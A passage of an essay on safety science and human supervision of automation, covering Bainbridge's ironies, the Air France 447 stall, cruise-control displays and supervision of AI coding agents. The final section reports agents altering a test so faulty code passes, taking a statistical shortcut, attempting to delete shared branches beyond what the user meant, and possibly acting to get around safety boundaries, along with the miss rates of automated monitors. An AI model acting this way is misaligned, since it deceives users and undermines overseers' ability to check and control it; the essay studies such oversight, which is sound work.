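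Leveson edited the field's first book with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but she rejected this account of its history. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers do now or have done for at least 70 years. Her complaint has some merit, because an engineer who designs a lock for train doors is working on how the system should behave in normal service and doesn't need to wait for an accident.

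In his review *Debates and politics in safety science*, Haavik (2021) likewise observes that Safety-I is Hollnagel's own construct and that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label. He also collects other criticisms of the resilience school, including that its ideas are hard to distinguish from earlier research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers. That research had also studied why dangerous work usually goes well. Haavik found that resilience researchers had offered little factual argument in reply.

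The criticism in Haavik's review that matters most for Rasmussen's proposal is that Safety-II doesn't define success clearly enough, and that it turns back into Safety-I once somebody defines the boundaries of success. By a simple count, a crew that completes 1,000 shifts with a protection switched off has succeeded 1,000 times. An observer needs some idea of the boundary to say that something was wrong with those shifts, but Safety-II was meant to work without one.

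Defenders can answer part of this by arguing that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, so a researcher who looks only at accidents will misjudge which adjustments are dangerous. That point about evidence is sound, and it applies to an investigator who blames a skipped check without asking how often crews skip it safely. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since argued in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can worsen the problems they are meant to solve. This may have happened with Norway's skid courses. But neither argument refutes Leveson's description of her own profession or supplies the missing definition of success.

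Haavik takes no side on these criticisms, but thinks the debates have stalled because they hide deeper disagreements about complexity and uncertainty. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, blame a lack of empirical progress across the whole field and want researchers to spend more time describing ordinary work before they prescribe changes to it. That would help here, since nobody has followed similar organisations as they adopt constraints, reserves or deliberate testing and compared the results.

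### Matching the response to what is unknown

The choice between resilience and risk control should depend more on how much people know about what could go wrong than on how complex the system is. Grotan and Storseth (2011) cite a recommendation by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn to prefer resilience over risk control in complex systems, which is too broad as a general rule. A chemical plant is complex, but its engineers know a good deal about what could explode, and it would be reckless to replace a pressure relief valve with a more adaptable crew.

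| What people don't know | Most suitable response | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How a known hazard might come about | Constraints built into the design | Somebody having identified the hazard |
| Where the limit is, when failures are small and reversible | Deliberate testing | A reliable way to stop the test |
| Whether other people's decisions have moved the limit | Shared measurements and frequent reports from operators | Managers acting on the reports |
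| How much risk is acceptable | A limit agreed openly and in advance | Including the people who bear the risk |
| What kind of trouble will come next | Spare capacity and authority to use it early | Protecting the reserve from cuts |

Most organisations need several of these at once. A hospital can fit connectors that physically prevent staff from attaching the wrong gas, agree on a staffing limit with its nurses, and keep people on call for emergencies nobody has foreseen. Risk analysis remains useful for the parts of the system that engineers understand, and a tool like Krasnovsky's observer can track the distance to a limit once people have declared one.

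The hardest case is a hazard that may be catastrophic and irreversible, and whose boundary nobody can calculate. Engineers can't test for the boundary by causing small failures, and a crew may have no time to adapt after crossing it. A large safety margin is the best protection available, even though Rasmussen was right that people under pressure will gradually reduce it. Someone outside the chain of production therefore needs the authority to protect the margin, and anyone who wants to reduce it should have to show that doing so is safe.

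## People supervising automated machines

An operator who hands a process over to automation still has to watch the boundary of safe operation, and also the boundary beyond which the automation can no longer do the job.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front, shows how the two differ. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), 37.5 metres apart, and the system can slow the rear car by at most 2.75 metres a second every second, about a third of the car's braking power. If the front car brakes at 6 metres a second every second, it stops after 52 metres, which leaves the rear car about 90 metres to stop. The system needs 114 metres, so once the front car starts to brake that hard, the system cannot prevent a collision alone. A driver who takes over and brakes at 8 metres a second every second can still avoid one, but has to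 start within about four seconds.

In those four seconds, the driver has to notice that this braking is harder than the gentle braking the system has handled all morning. After months of leaving the spacing to the system, the driver has had little practice at judging it, and if the system seldom fails, the driver has had few chances to learn which situations it can't handle.

Soldiers who operate air defences have had the same change of role. Gun crews used to look and listen for aircraft and shoot at whatever threatened them. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a paper for the US Army, describes how the Patriot missile system took over much of that work and turned its operators into supervisors. In both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while people monitored it. It also engaged friendly forces an "unacceptable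 number" of times because it misclassified what it was tracking. To prevent such mistakes, operators need to know when to doubt the system's classifications, and knowing the missile's range is not enough.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of the supervisor's problem. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, usually including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

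Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. If the process then responds badly, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

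Knowledge fades too, and people learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

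Watching a machine is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose the cooling jacket of the reaction vessel from earlier sections slowly clogs. An automatic controller opens the water valve a little further each day, keeping the temperature where it should be. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the temperature starts to climb, when there is no spare cooling left. Bainbridge wanted automation to monitor for such unusual movements and to make its own failures obvious. A display of the valve position would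 show the problem weeks before the temperature rose.

Her most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, then asks an operator to check those decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. She preferred automatic shutdown for plants that can shut down cheaply and simply, but an aircraft in flight cannot do this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience on the job.

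Automation can still make work safer overall, even when operators lose practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator works 800 hours a year with a system that hands back control every 100 hours, and mishandles 1% of these takeovers. That is one mishandled takeover about every 12 years. A better system hands back control only every 10,000 hours, but the operator, now out of practice, mishandles 20% of takeovers. The interval still grows to about 60 years. Even if the operator mishandled every takeover, it would be about 12 years, the same as before. But if the operator had kept the original skill, it would be about 1,250 years, so a designer who counts only the improvement from 12 to 60 years overlooks most of the possible gain.

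### Limits built into the controls

Aircraft designers can build some boundaries into the controls, which is called envelope protection. On the Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers that work out how far to move the control surfaces. The computers' usual programming, called normal law, limits the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed, and the stress a manoeuvre can put on it, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. Normal law also limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

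These are hard limits, which the pilot can't override while normal law is active. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can go past it with enough force.

| | Hard limit | Soft limit |
|---|---|---|
| In an emergency | The pilot can pull fully back at once without judging how far is safe | The pilot has to judge whether to go further |
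| When crossing the limit is the only way out | The pilot can't | The pilot can |
| When the pilot is wrong | The limit holds | The pilot can override it |
| What the pilot learns | That the controls are safe to use fully | How the controls feel near the limit |

Two accidents from earlier sections illustrate both weaknesses. A hard limit might have stopped the China Airlines crew from overstressing their aircraft to recover from a dive, while the Colgan Air crew overrode a system that was correctly acting to prevent a stall. Two accidents can't settle which design is safer. That would require counting how often each kind of limit saves an aircraft and how often it hinders the crew.

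The two designs also give pilots different practice. With a soft limit, growing resistance in the controls lets pilots feel where the boundary is, though airline pilots seldom fly close enough to feel it. With a hard limit, pilots may learn that pulling back is always safe, which is true only while the protection works.

In conventional aircraft, pilots must keep pulling the stick further back to hold their height as the speed falls, so its position gives them another cue that they are getting slow. Many airliners also have a device that shakes the control column near a stall. On the A330, the computers hold the flight path without extra pulling. Regulators accepted the loss of the stick-position cue because the protections would keep the aircraft from stalling, but the cue is still missing when the protections are unavailable.

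The protections can stop working because they rely on airspeed measurements. The main computers compare three measurements and normally use the middle value. If one differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those also disagree, the computers switch to alternate law, in which the aircraft can stall. Comparing measurements works well when a single sensor fails, but ice can block all three sensors at once. A soft limit that used the same measurements would be just as vulnerable.

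### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate law. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

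The original fault made the left-hand display show the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for about a minute at most. According to the BEA, the aircraft needed only moderate corrections, mainly to keep its wings level. The co-pilot who was flying also pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and within a minute of the disconnection was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. It rose to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell at around 10,000 feet a minute.

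Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds, or the shaking of the aircraft. The co-pilot who was not flying had said aloud that they had lost the speeds and were in alternate law, but the BEA thought the one flying may not have grasped what this implied. He may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

The displays gave him little help. When the computers rejected the speed measurements, the mark for the stall-warning speed disappeared from the speed scale, and no instrument showed the angle of attack. Guide bars on the main display vanished and came back, at times directing him to raise the nose. Another warning had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, which may have made the stall warning harder to pick out.

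He may even have been worried about the wrong boundary. In normal cruise, the speed scale shows the upper limit about ten knots above the current speed, and the lower limit is about 30 knots below it and barely visible. Pilots had also learned to associate shaking with flying too fast, although an A330 shakes in this way only near a stall. At one point he said he had the impression they "have speed", and he reduced the thrust.

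Later, the warning became misleading. To avoid false alarms, the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when every measured speed is below 60 knots, and the stall warning then stops. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and it stopped. The aircraft was probably beyond recovery by then, but a warning that behaves this way could give an operator the wrong idea of where the boundary lies.

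Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, knowing the warning was coming. At high altitude, an A330 cruises about 40 knots above the speed at which the stall warning sounds, but only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that triggers it. Pulling back increases that angle at once, before the speed falls, so the warning can sound almost immediately even when the speed margin looks large.

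The co-pilot may also have learned the wrong response from practice at low altitude. He set full thrust and held the nose high, which resembles the stall procedure for take-off. Engines have spare power near the ground, but at 37,000 feet they could not restore the speed, so he needed to descend.

In about 1990, the captain had practised a stall at 33,000 feet in a simulator while qualifying on another type of aircraft. He returned to the cockpit a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not identify the stall either. Because he had missed the start of the emergency and had very little time, his case is weak evidence about whether recent practice could have helped.

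Other crews had lost their airspeed indications in cruise without straying far from their flight path, so the gap in training did not make an accident inevitable. But they too had often doubted the stall warning, and many had not applied the procedure. The BEA concluded that other crews might well react to the first brief warnings as this one had. It criticised a safety model in which pilots first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right entry in a "dictionary of procedures". This crew never got as far as looking for the procedure. Rasmussen's objection to relying on a planned path applies here, because a technically adequate procedure was available but the pilots didn't recognise that they should be following it.

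Hollnagel and Dekker regard people's variability as an asset and argue that few of the usual safety remedies would work without it. Flight 447 complicates that view because the co-pilot's variable response turned a brief instrument fault into a stall, and doing less would have been safer. Variability is an asset when people can tell whether an adjustment is helping.

The accident can't show whether a better display or better training would have saved the aircraft, because the crew had neither. The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring an instrument that shows the angle of attack.

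### Showing a driver what cruise control can't do

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested whether a continuous display would help drivers supervise their automation. The display, based on the principles of ecological interface design, showed a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. The shape sank as the time gap to the car ahead shrank, grew taller as a collision drew nearer, and grew wider as the cars closed faster. It was a triangle when the driver was catching up and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Fixed lines marked the most braking the system could provide. The shape faded when heavy rain interfered with the radar and froze whenever the sensor lost the other car.

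Twenty-four drivers used a driving simulator, some with the display and some without. Each made four 20-minute drives, two of them with cruise control available. In the heavy-traffic drives, the car ahead repeatedly braked too hard for the cruise control to handle. In the rain drives, the radar failed for up to about five seconds at a time, and the car could speed up because it no longer detected the one in front.

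In traffic, drivers with the display braked more often when the system reached its limit. Their reaction times stayed much the same as the failures became more severe, while the other drivers' reaction times got longer. The drivers without the display had five collisions, and those with it had none. If the five collisions were independent, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 16, or more often if one driver had several of them.

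The display made no significant difference to braking in rain. Drivers tended to switch the system off when it rained, so they encountered few failures and braked only 46 times in response to them. They could see the rain and may not have needed the display to distrust the radar.

Seppelt and Lee also grouped drivers' takeovers from the system by how much time was left before a collision. In traffic, drivers with the display made nine early takeovers, with plenty of time left, compared with two by drivers without it. But the most dangerous takeovers, with less than a second and a half left, were about equally common, with 18 among drivers with the display and 17 among those without. The display seems to have added early takeovers without getting rid of the late ones.

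The comparison group had no display, so it is hard to say which part of the display helped. Information about distance and closing speed might have been enough without the lines that marked the system's limits. The display helped drivers keep a steadier distance when they drove without cruise control. Seppelt and Lee suggested that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but testing this would have required a third group with a collision warning.

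They also gave their drivers an unusual amount of practice. A driver who left cruise control on for the whole drive would have experienced 44 failures in 20 minutes. Drivers relied on the system less as the failures grew worse, and they were slow to rely on it again once it became dependable. On real roads, where a failure might come once in several months, a driver would have far fewer chances to learn what a change in the yellow shape meant.

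### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles state a boundary in words by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road type, speed, daylight and weather, in which an automated driving system is meant to work. A system might be designed to drive only on motorways, below 100 km/h, when it isn't raining heavily. Outside those conditions, someone or something else has to drive, or the vehicle has to stop safely.

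Drivers can monitor some of these conditions more easily than others. They can read the speed and see that the car has left the motorway, but "heavy rain" is a matter of degree, and the radar may work poorly before the driver would call the rain heavy. Other limits depend on what other drivers do. The simulated cruise control worked between 20 and 85 mph, so a driver at 55 was well within its speed range, but the car ahead could push the system past its braking limit in an instant.

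Like the retry limit in software, the declared domain may differ from the real boundary. If a cautious manufacturer excludes conditions that its system usually handles, drivers may notice and stop taking the stated limits seriously. Declaring too wide a domain is more dangerous, because the system can fail in a situation its designers overlooked, where drivers have been told to expect it to work.

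Early studies of adaptive cruise control, which Seppelt and Lee review, found that drivers had a poor grasp of its limits. In 1995, Nilsson reported that drivers approaching a stationary queue in plain view failed to intervene because they believed the system could deal with it. Two years later, Stanton and colleagues made the system accelerate unexpectedly during routine driving, and a third of the cases ended in a collision. These studies show that drivers can misjudge the automation even when they see the road clearly. The systems were new to the public at the time, so the findings can't establish what drivers know today.

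In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes relied on it more appropriately. Drivers can read this kind of explanation in an owner's manual, but they can't learn from it that the car is approaching a limit of its automation now.

### Lost skill and skill never gained

A pilot who mostly supervises automation can log many flying hours but get little practice at flying by hand. In the six months before the accident, the co-pilot flying Air France 447 logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If each take-off and landing involved ten minutes of manual flying, he flew by hand for less than six hours, or about 1.5% of his time. Hardly any of that would have been at cruising height, because airline pilots did not fly manually there, as the BEA notes.

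His colleague had not landed an A330 for more than two months, so he had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep up the recent experience his licence required. The rules made pilots keep in practice at landing but had no similar requirement for high-altitude handling.

Air France carried out an internal safety review after several events and accidents. The review found that handling skills were sometimes poor among long-haul pilots and pilots the airline had trained from scratch. It also found a notable loss of general aeronautical knowledge. These findings fit Bainbridge's account, but the review didn't isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots also make fewer landings than short-haul pilots, which could explain some of their poor handling.

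The finding covers both pilots who may have lost a skill and pilots who never had it because they trained on automated aircraft from the start. A refresher may be enough for the first group, but the second needs to learn the skill properly. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test the same people without automation before and after a period of using it, and compare them with similar people who kept working by hand.

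### Can a visible limit replace practice?

A visible limit seems most useful when the operator already knows how to respond. The display in Seppelt and Lee's simulator helped drivers know when to brake, which every driver does daily. An angle-of-attack indicator might have shown the Air France co-pilots that they were stalling, but they would still have had to push the nose down and accept losing height, in an aircraft that behaved differently from how it had in their exercises.

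People also need practice to understand a display. Comans partly blamed the unclear result of his second experiment on too little training. Bainbridge warned that a display that makes everything easy to take in may teach people little about how the process works, because they remember information better when they have had to think about it. They would then do well only while the display was available. On Flight 447, the fault that removed the protections also removed part of the display.

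There is a case for showing operators a safety limit through a source that doesn't depend on the automation's own sensors, and for training them with the display switched off some of the time. Good displays still matter, because even a practised operator may respond late if they can't see how close the limit is.

An experiment could separate the effects of displaying the limits and practising taking over. Researchers could give different groups of supervisors the display, the practice, both or neither, then give everyone a surprise failure some months later. If the group with only the display did as well as the group with both, companies could save a lot of simulator time. Until someone has shown this, it would be unwise to reduce practice because of a new display, especially for a response that operators never use in ordinary work.

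## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a company's database. The operator gives it a goal, and the agent chooses its method as it works, unlike an autopilot, whose designers know how it will hold a course. The operator therefore has to judge the agent's method as well as the result.

With step approval, the agent stops before each action and waits for the operator to agree. With bounded autonomy, the operator decides beforehand which files, networks and accounts the agent may use and how much money it may spend, then lets it work freely within those limits, watching and interrupting when necessary. Bounded autonomy is closer to what Rasmussen wanted. Step approval is more like having an inspector check every act, although nobody has planned the agent's path in advance.

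Many products combine technical limits with approval requirements. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to ask.

### One coding task, supervised both ways

Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent takes 40 actions. Reading files needs no approval under either arrangement. The boundary also lets the agent edit files and run tests in the project folder, but it blocks network connections until the developer approves them.

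| Action | Number | Decisions with step approval | Decisions with a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing project files | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Running tests | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Downloading software | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sending the change to the shared code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 4 |

Two of the 40 actions are mistakes. In one edit, the agent changes a test to accept double tax as correct. In a later test run, it uses a settings file that points to the real customer database, so the test will delete orders there when it finishes.

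With step approval, the developer gets a prompt for both the altered test and the dangerous test run. The prompt shows the edit in full, so a careful reader could catch it. But the dangerous run uses the same command as the ten harmless ones, so the developer will probably approve it. With the boundary, that run needs permission to reach the database, and a request to connect to an unfamiliar server stands out among four decisions. The altered test causes no prompt, because the agent may edit anything in the folder. The developer will find it only by watching the work or reading the finished change.

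Sandboxes have reduced the number of decisions in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sandbox allowed 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox limiting both folders and network connections cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. These figures measure how often the agent interrupts people, not how many harmful actions took place inside the sandbox.

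### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve just as many if 97% of the actions were harmless. The settings files are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, leaving a boundary that blocked very little. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among Codex users at OpenAI.

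Anthropic also had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

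The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a developer whose customers' data is at stake may check more carefully than they did. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout. However, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people will consider the direction of the work when asked, even when they have stopped reading individual commands.

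Asking the operator more questions can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose four of an agent's 100 actions are dangerous. If a guard sends the operator only the ten most suspicious actions, including three of the dangerous ones, the operator stays alert enough to catch 80% of those three, or 2.4 on average. If the guard sends all 100, the operator tires and catches only 30% of the four, or 1.2. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, though it did not test real reviewers.

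In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default on its individual and team plans, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't work. But he also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the check, and he wanted a way to run agents without access to anything they could badly damage. This approach is closer to Leveson's constraints than to Rasmussen's visible boundaries.

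### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users seem to move towards bounded autonomy on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

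Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to active monitoring. It also acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or correct something, and another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of this is ordinary steering, which shows that people are paying attention but not whether they would notice a hazard.

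Among other companies' agents running on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be supervising least closely where the work is hardest to check.

Researchers have begun to directly compare ways of supervising AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave 113 people from outside the software industry an assistant that took 18 actions in a simulated day. Some approved actions one at a time, some left the assistant on automatic, and some wrote their own permission rules. Participants took about 11 minutes on average, too short to show how months of supervising would affect their attention.

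### The fly that stood in for the group

Agents can fail without breaking any limit. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), written for the research organisation Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent them all.

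The answer was close enough to pass. If five flies move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres a second, the third fly's speed equals the average of 10, but in the next experiment it may not. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. The agent had used only the data they gave it, so restricting its access to files or networks would not have stopped it.

Ryo, the lead researcher, used a better kind of check for a second task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two curves rose together, something had gone wrong before the labelling started. The plot makes a constraint of the fly's body visible, much as an ecological interface would. But it can still look right when every label is attached to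 the wrong video frame, which can happen if the agent overlooks that one programming language used in the laboratory counts from zero and another from one.

Passi and Singh conclude that oversight has four components:

- Knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation of its actions, in a form the operator can interpret.
- Control over its tools, data and direction.
- Intervention in time to prevent or repair a failure.

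Intervention depends on the other three, but they found that developers put most effort into intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their laboratory cases come mostly from scientists examining finished runs, so the cases are better evidence about checking an agent's work afterwards than about interrupting it.

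The four components overlap with Rasmussen's visible boundary and coping skills, but Passi and Singh develop them without drawing on him. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) do the same in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They start from Bainbridge's ironies of automation and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. This warning is based on reasoning, and they call for research to test it.

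### An ecological interface for agents

One author does draw on Rasmussen directly. Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, cites Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 paper and proposes an ecological interface for agents. In place of a progress bar, the operator would see a live map of the agent's work on four levels. For the tax repair, these might be:

| Level | What the operator would see |
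|---|---|
| Purpose | Charge each customer tax once |
| Logic of the plan | Find where the second charge comes from, then remove it |
| Tools | File editor, test program |
| Execution | The lines of code and data involved |

The agent would also show how certain it was about different branches of the task, and would ask for approval of its sub-goals before carrying them out. Supervisors would again be approving steps, but the steps would be larger decisions, which may suit people who reject plans more readily than commands. Simões-Marques has not tested the design with users.

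The levels here describe the agent's plan, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen's original levels describe the plant, which constrains the operator whatever the current plan is. A developer could see that the agent was following its plan perfectly and still miss that a test was about to delete real orders. A display closer to the original idea would map the shop, showing which programs use the tax calculation, which database holds real customers' records and what staff can restore from a backup. It could also mark the agent's next action on that map.

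The layout of the display also matters. In the experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent's written plan beside its live actions on a web page. Dividing their attention made them less aware of manipulative designs on the page. The paper recommends putting short cues on the page itself. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tests a graph-based display for coding agents by measuring comprehension, workload and trust. Its comprehension test comes after the agent has stopped, so it can't measure whether people would step in at the right moment.

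### Where agents differ from plants and aircraft

An agent's permissions are declared limits, like the retry limit in Krasnovsky's software, but harm may begin elsewhere. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that enforcing a developer's boundary is not evidence that the risk across the whole system is acceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The agent had the access it needed, but it was about to cross an intentional constraint, a limit set by what the user meant but had not stated.

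An agent's competence is harder still to display. A computer can calculate how steeply an aircraft can climb, but nobody can calculate when an agent will start to misread a task. Evaluators can measure success rates. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Like injury statistics, such a figure is an average, so supervisors can't use it to identify which task will fail. The agent's own hesitation is another clue. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that it may not stop at the right moments. Checks on the work, such as Ryo's plot, seem more promising than a gauge of the agent's ability.

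AI agents can act so quickly that their supervisors lose much of the time they need to cope with problems. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The record was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. If an agent acts every five seconds and the operator takes 30 seconds to notice a problem, the agent takes six more actions before anyone can stop it.

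That delay matters less if the operator can undo all six. A plant's recovery zone depends largely on physics, but software designers can often create one. For example, the shop could keep deleted orders for a week before erasing them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of other companies' agents were irreversible, though the estimate came from a model that judged each action without seeing everything that happened afterwards. An operator with limited attention could usefully focus on the irreversible actions.

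People supervising AI agents may need to tolerate small, reversible errors. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a two-week experiment in which a group of agents tried to build a large piece of software. According to Adomaitis, the agents got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect, and made progress once they could continue with imperfect code and repair it later. He wants control rooms for agents that show people where to direct their attention. He also borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term "absorbed coping" for skilled action without analysing every detail, an idea close to Rasmussen's coping skills.

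Unlike ice or steam, an AI agent may also act to get around a safety boundary, so the boundary must work even if the agent does not comply with it.

### Practice for the people in charge

The shop's developers could get the kind of varied, unannounced practice that helped pilots by supervising an agent on a copy of the shop and its orders, where losing orders would do no harm. A trainer might plant an altered test one week and a connection to the wrong database another week. The developers would also fix some faults without an agent.

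Others have proposed parts of this. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* points to the planted faults in pilots' simulator training. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work, rotation between tasks, and known errors planted in an agent's output. The employer could give someone who misses the errors a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. It would be a crude measure of performance, since a person who catches half of all errors on average will catch between three and seven out of ten about 89% of the time.

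Mitchell and colleagues tested none of these measures. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which recruited 44 people to work with a coding agent while smart glasses recorded where they looked. It examined how their checking changed over repeated tasks and whether a visible failure prompted them to check more closely. This tests how people react to a failure, but a study of a training programme would also have to show that any effect lasts and carries over to other kinds of failure.

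As with skid courses, a trial should also check whether trained people start to take more risk, in this case by granting their agents wider permissions.
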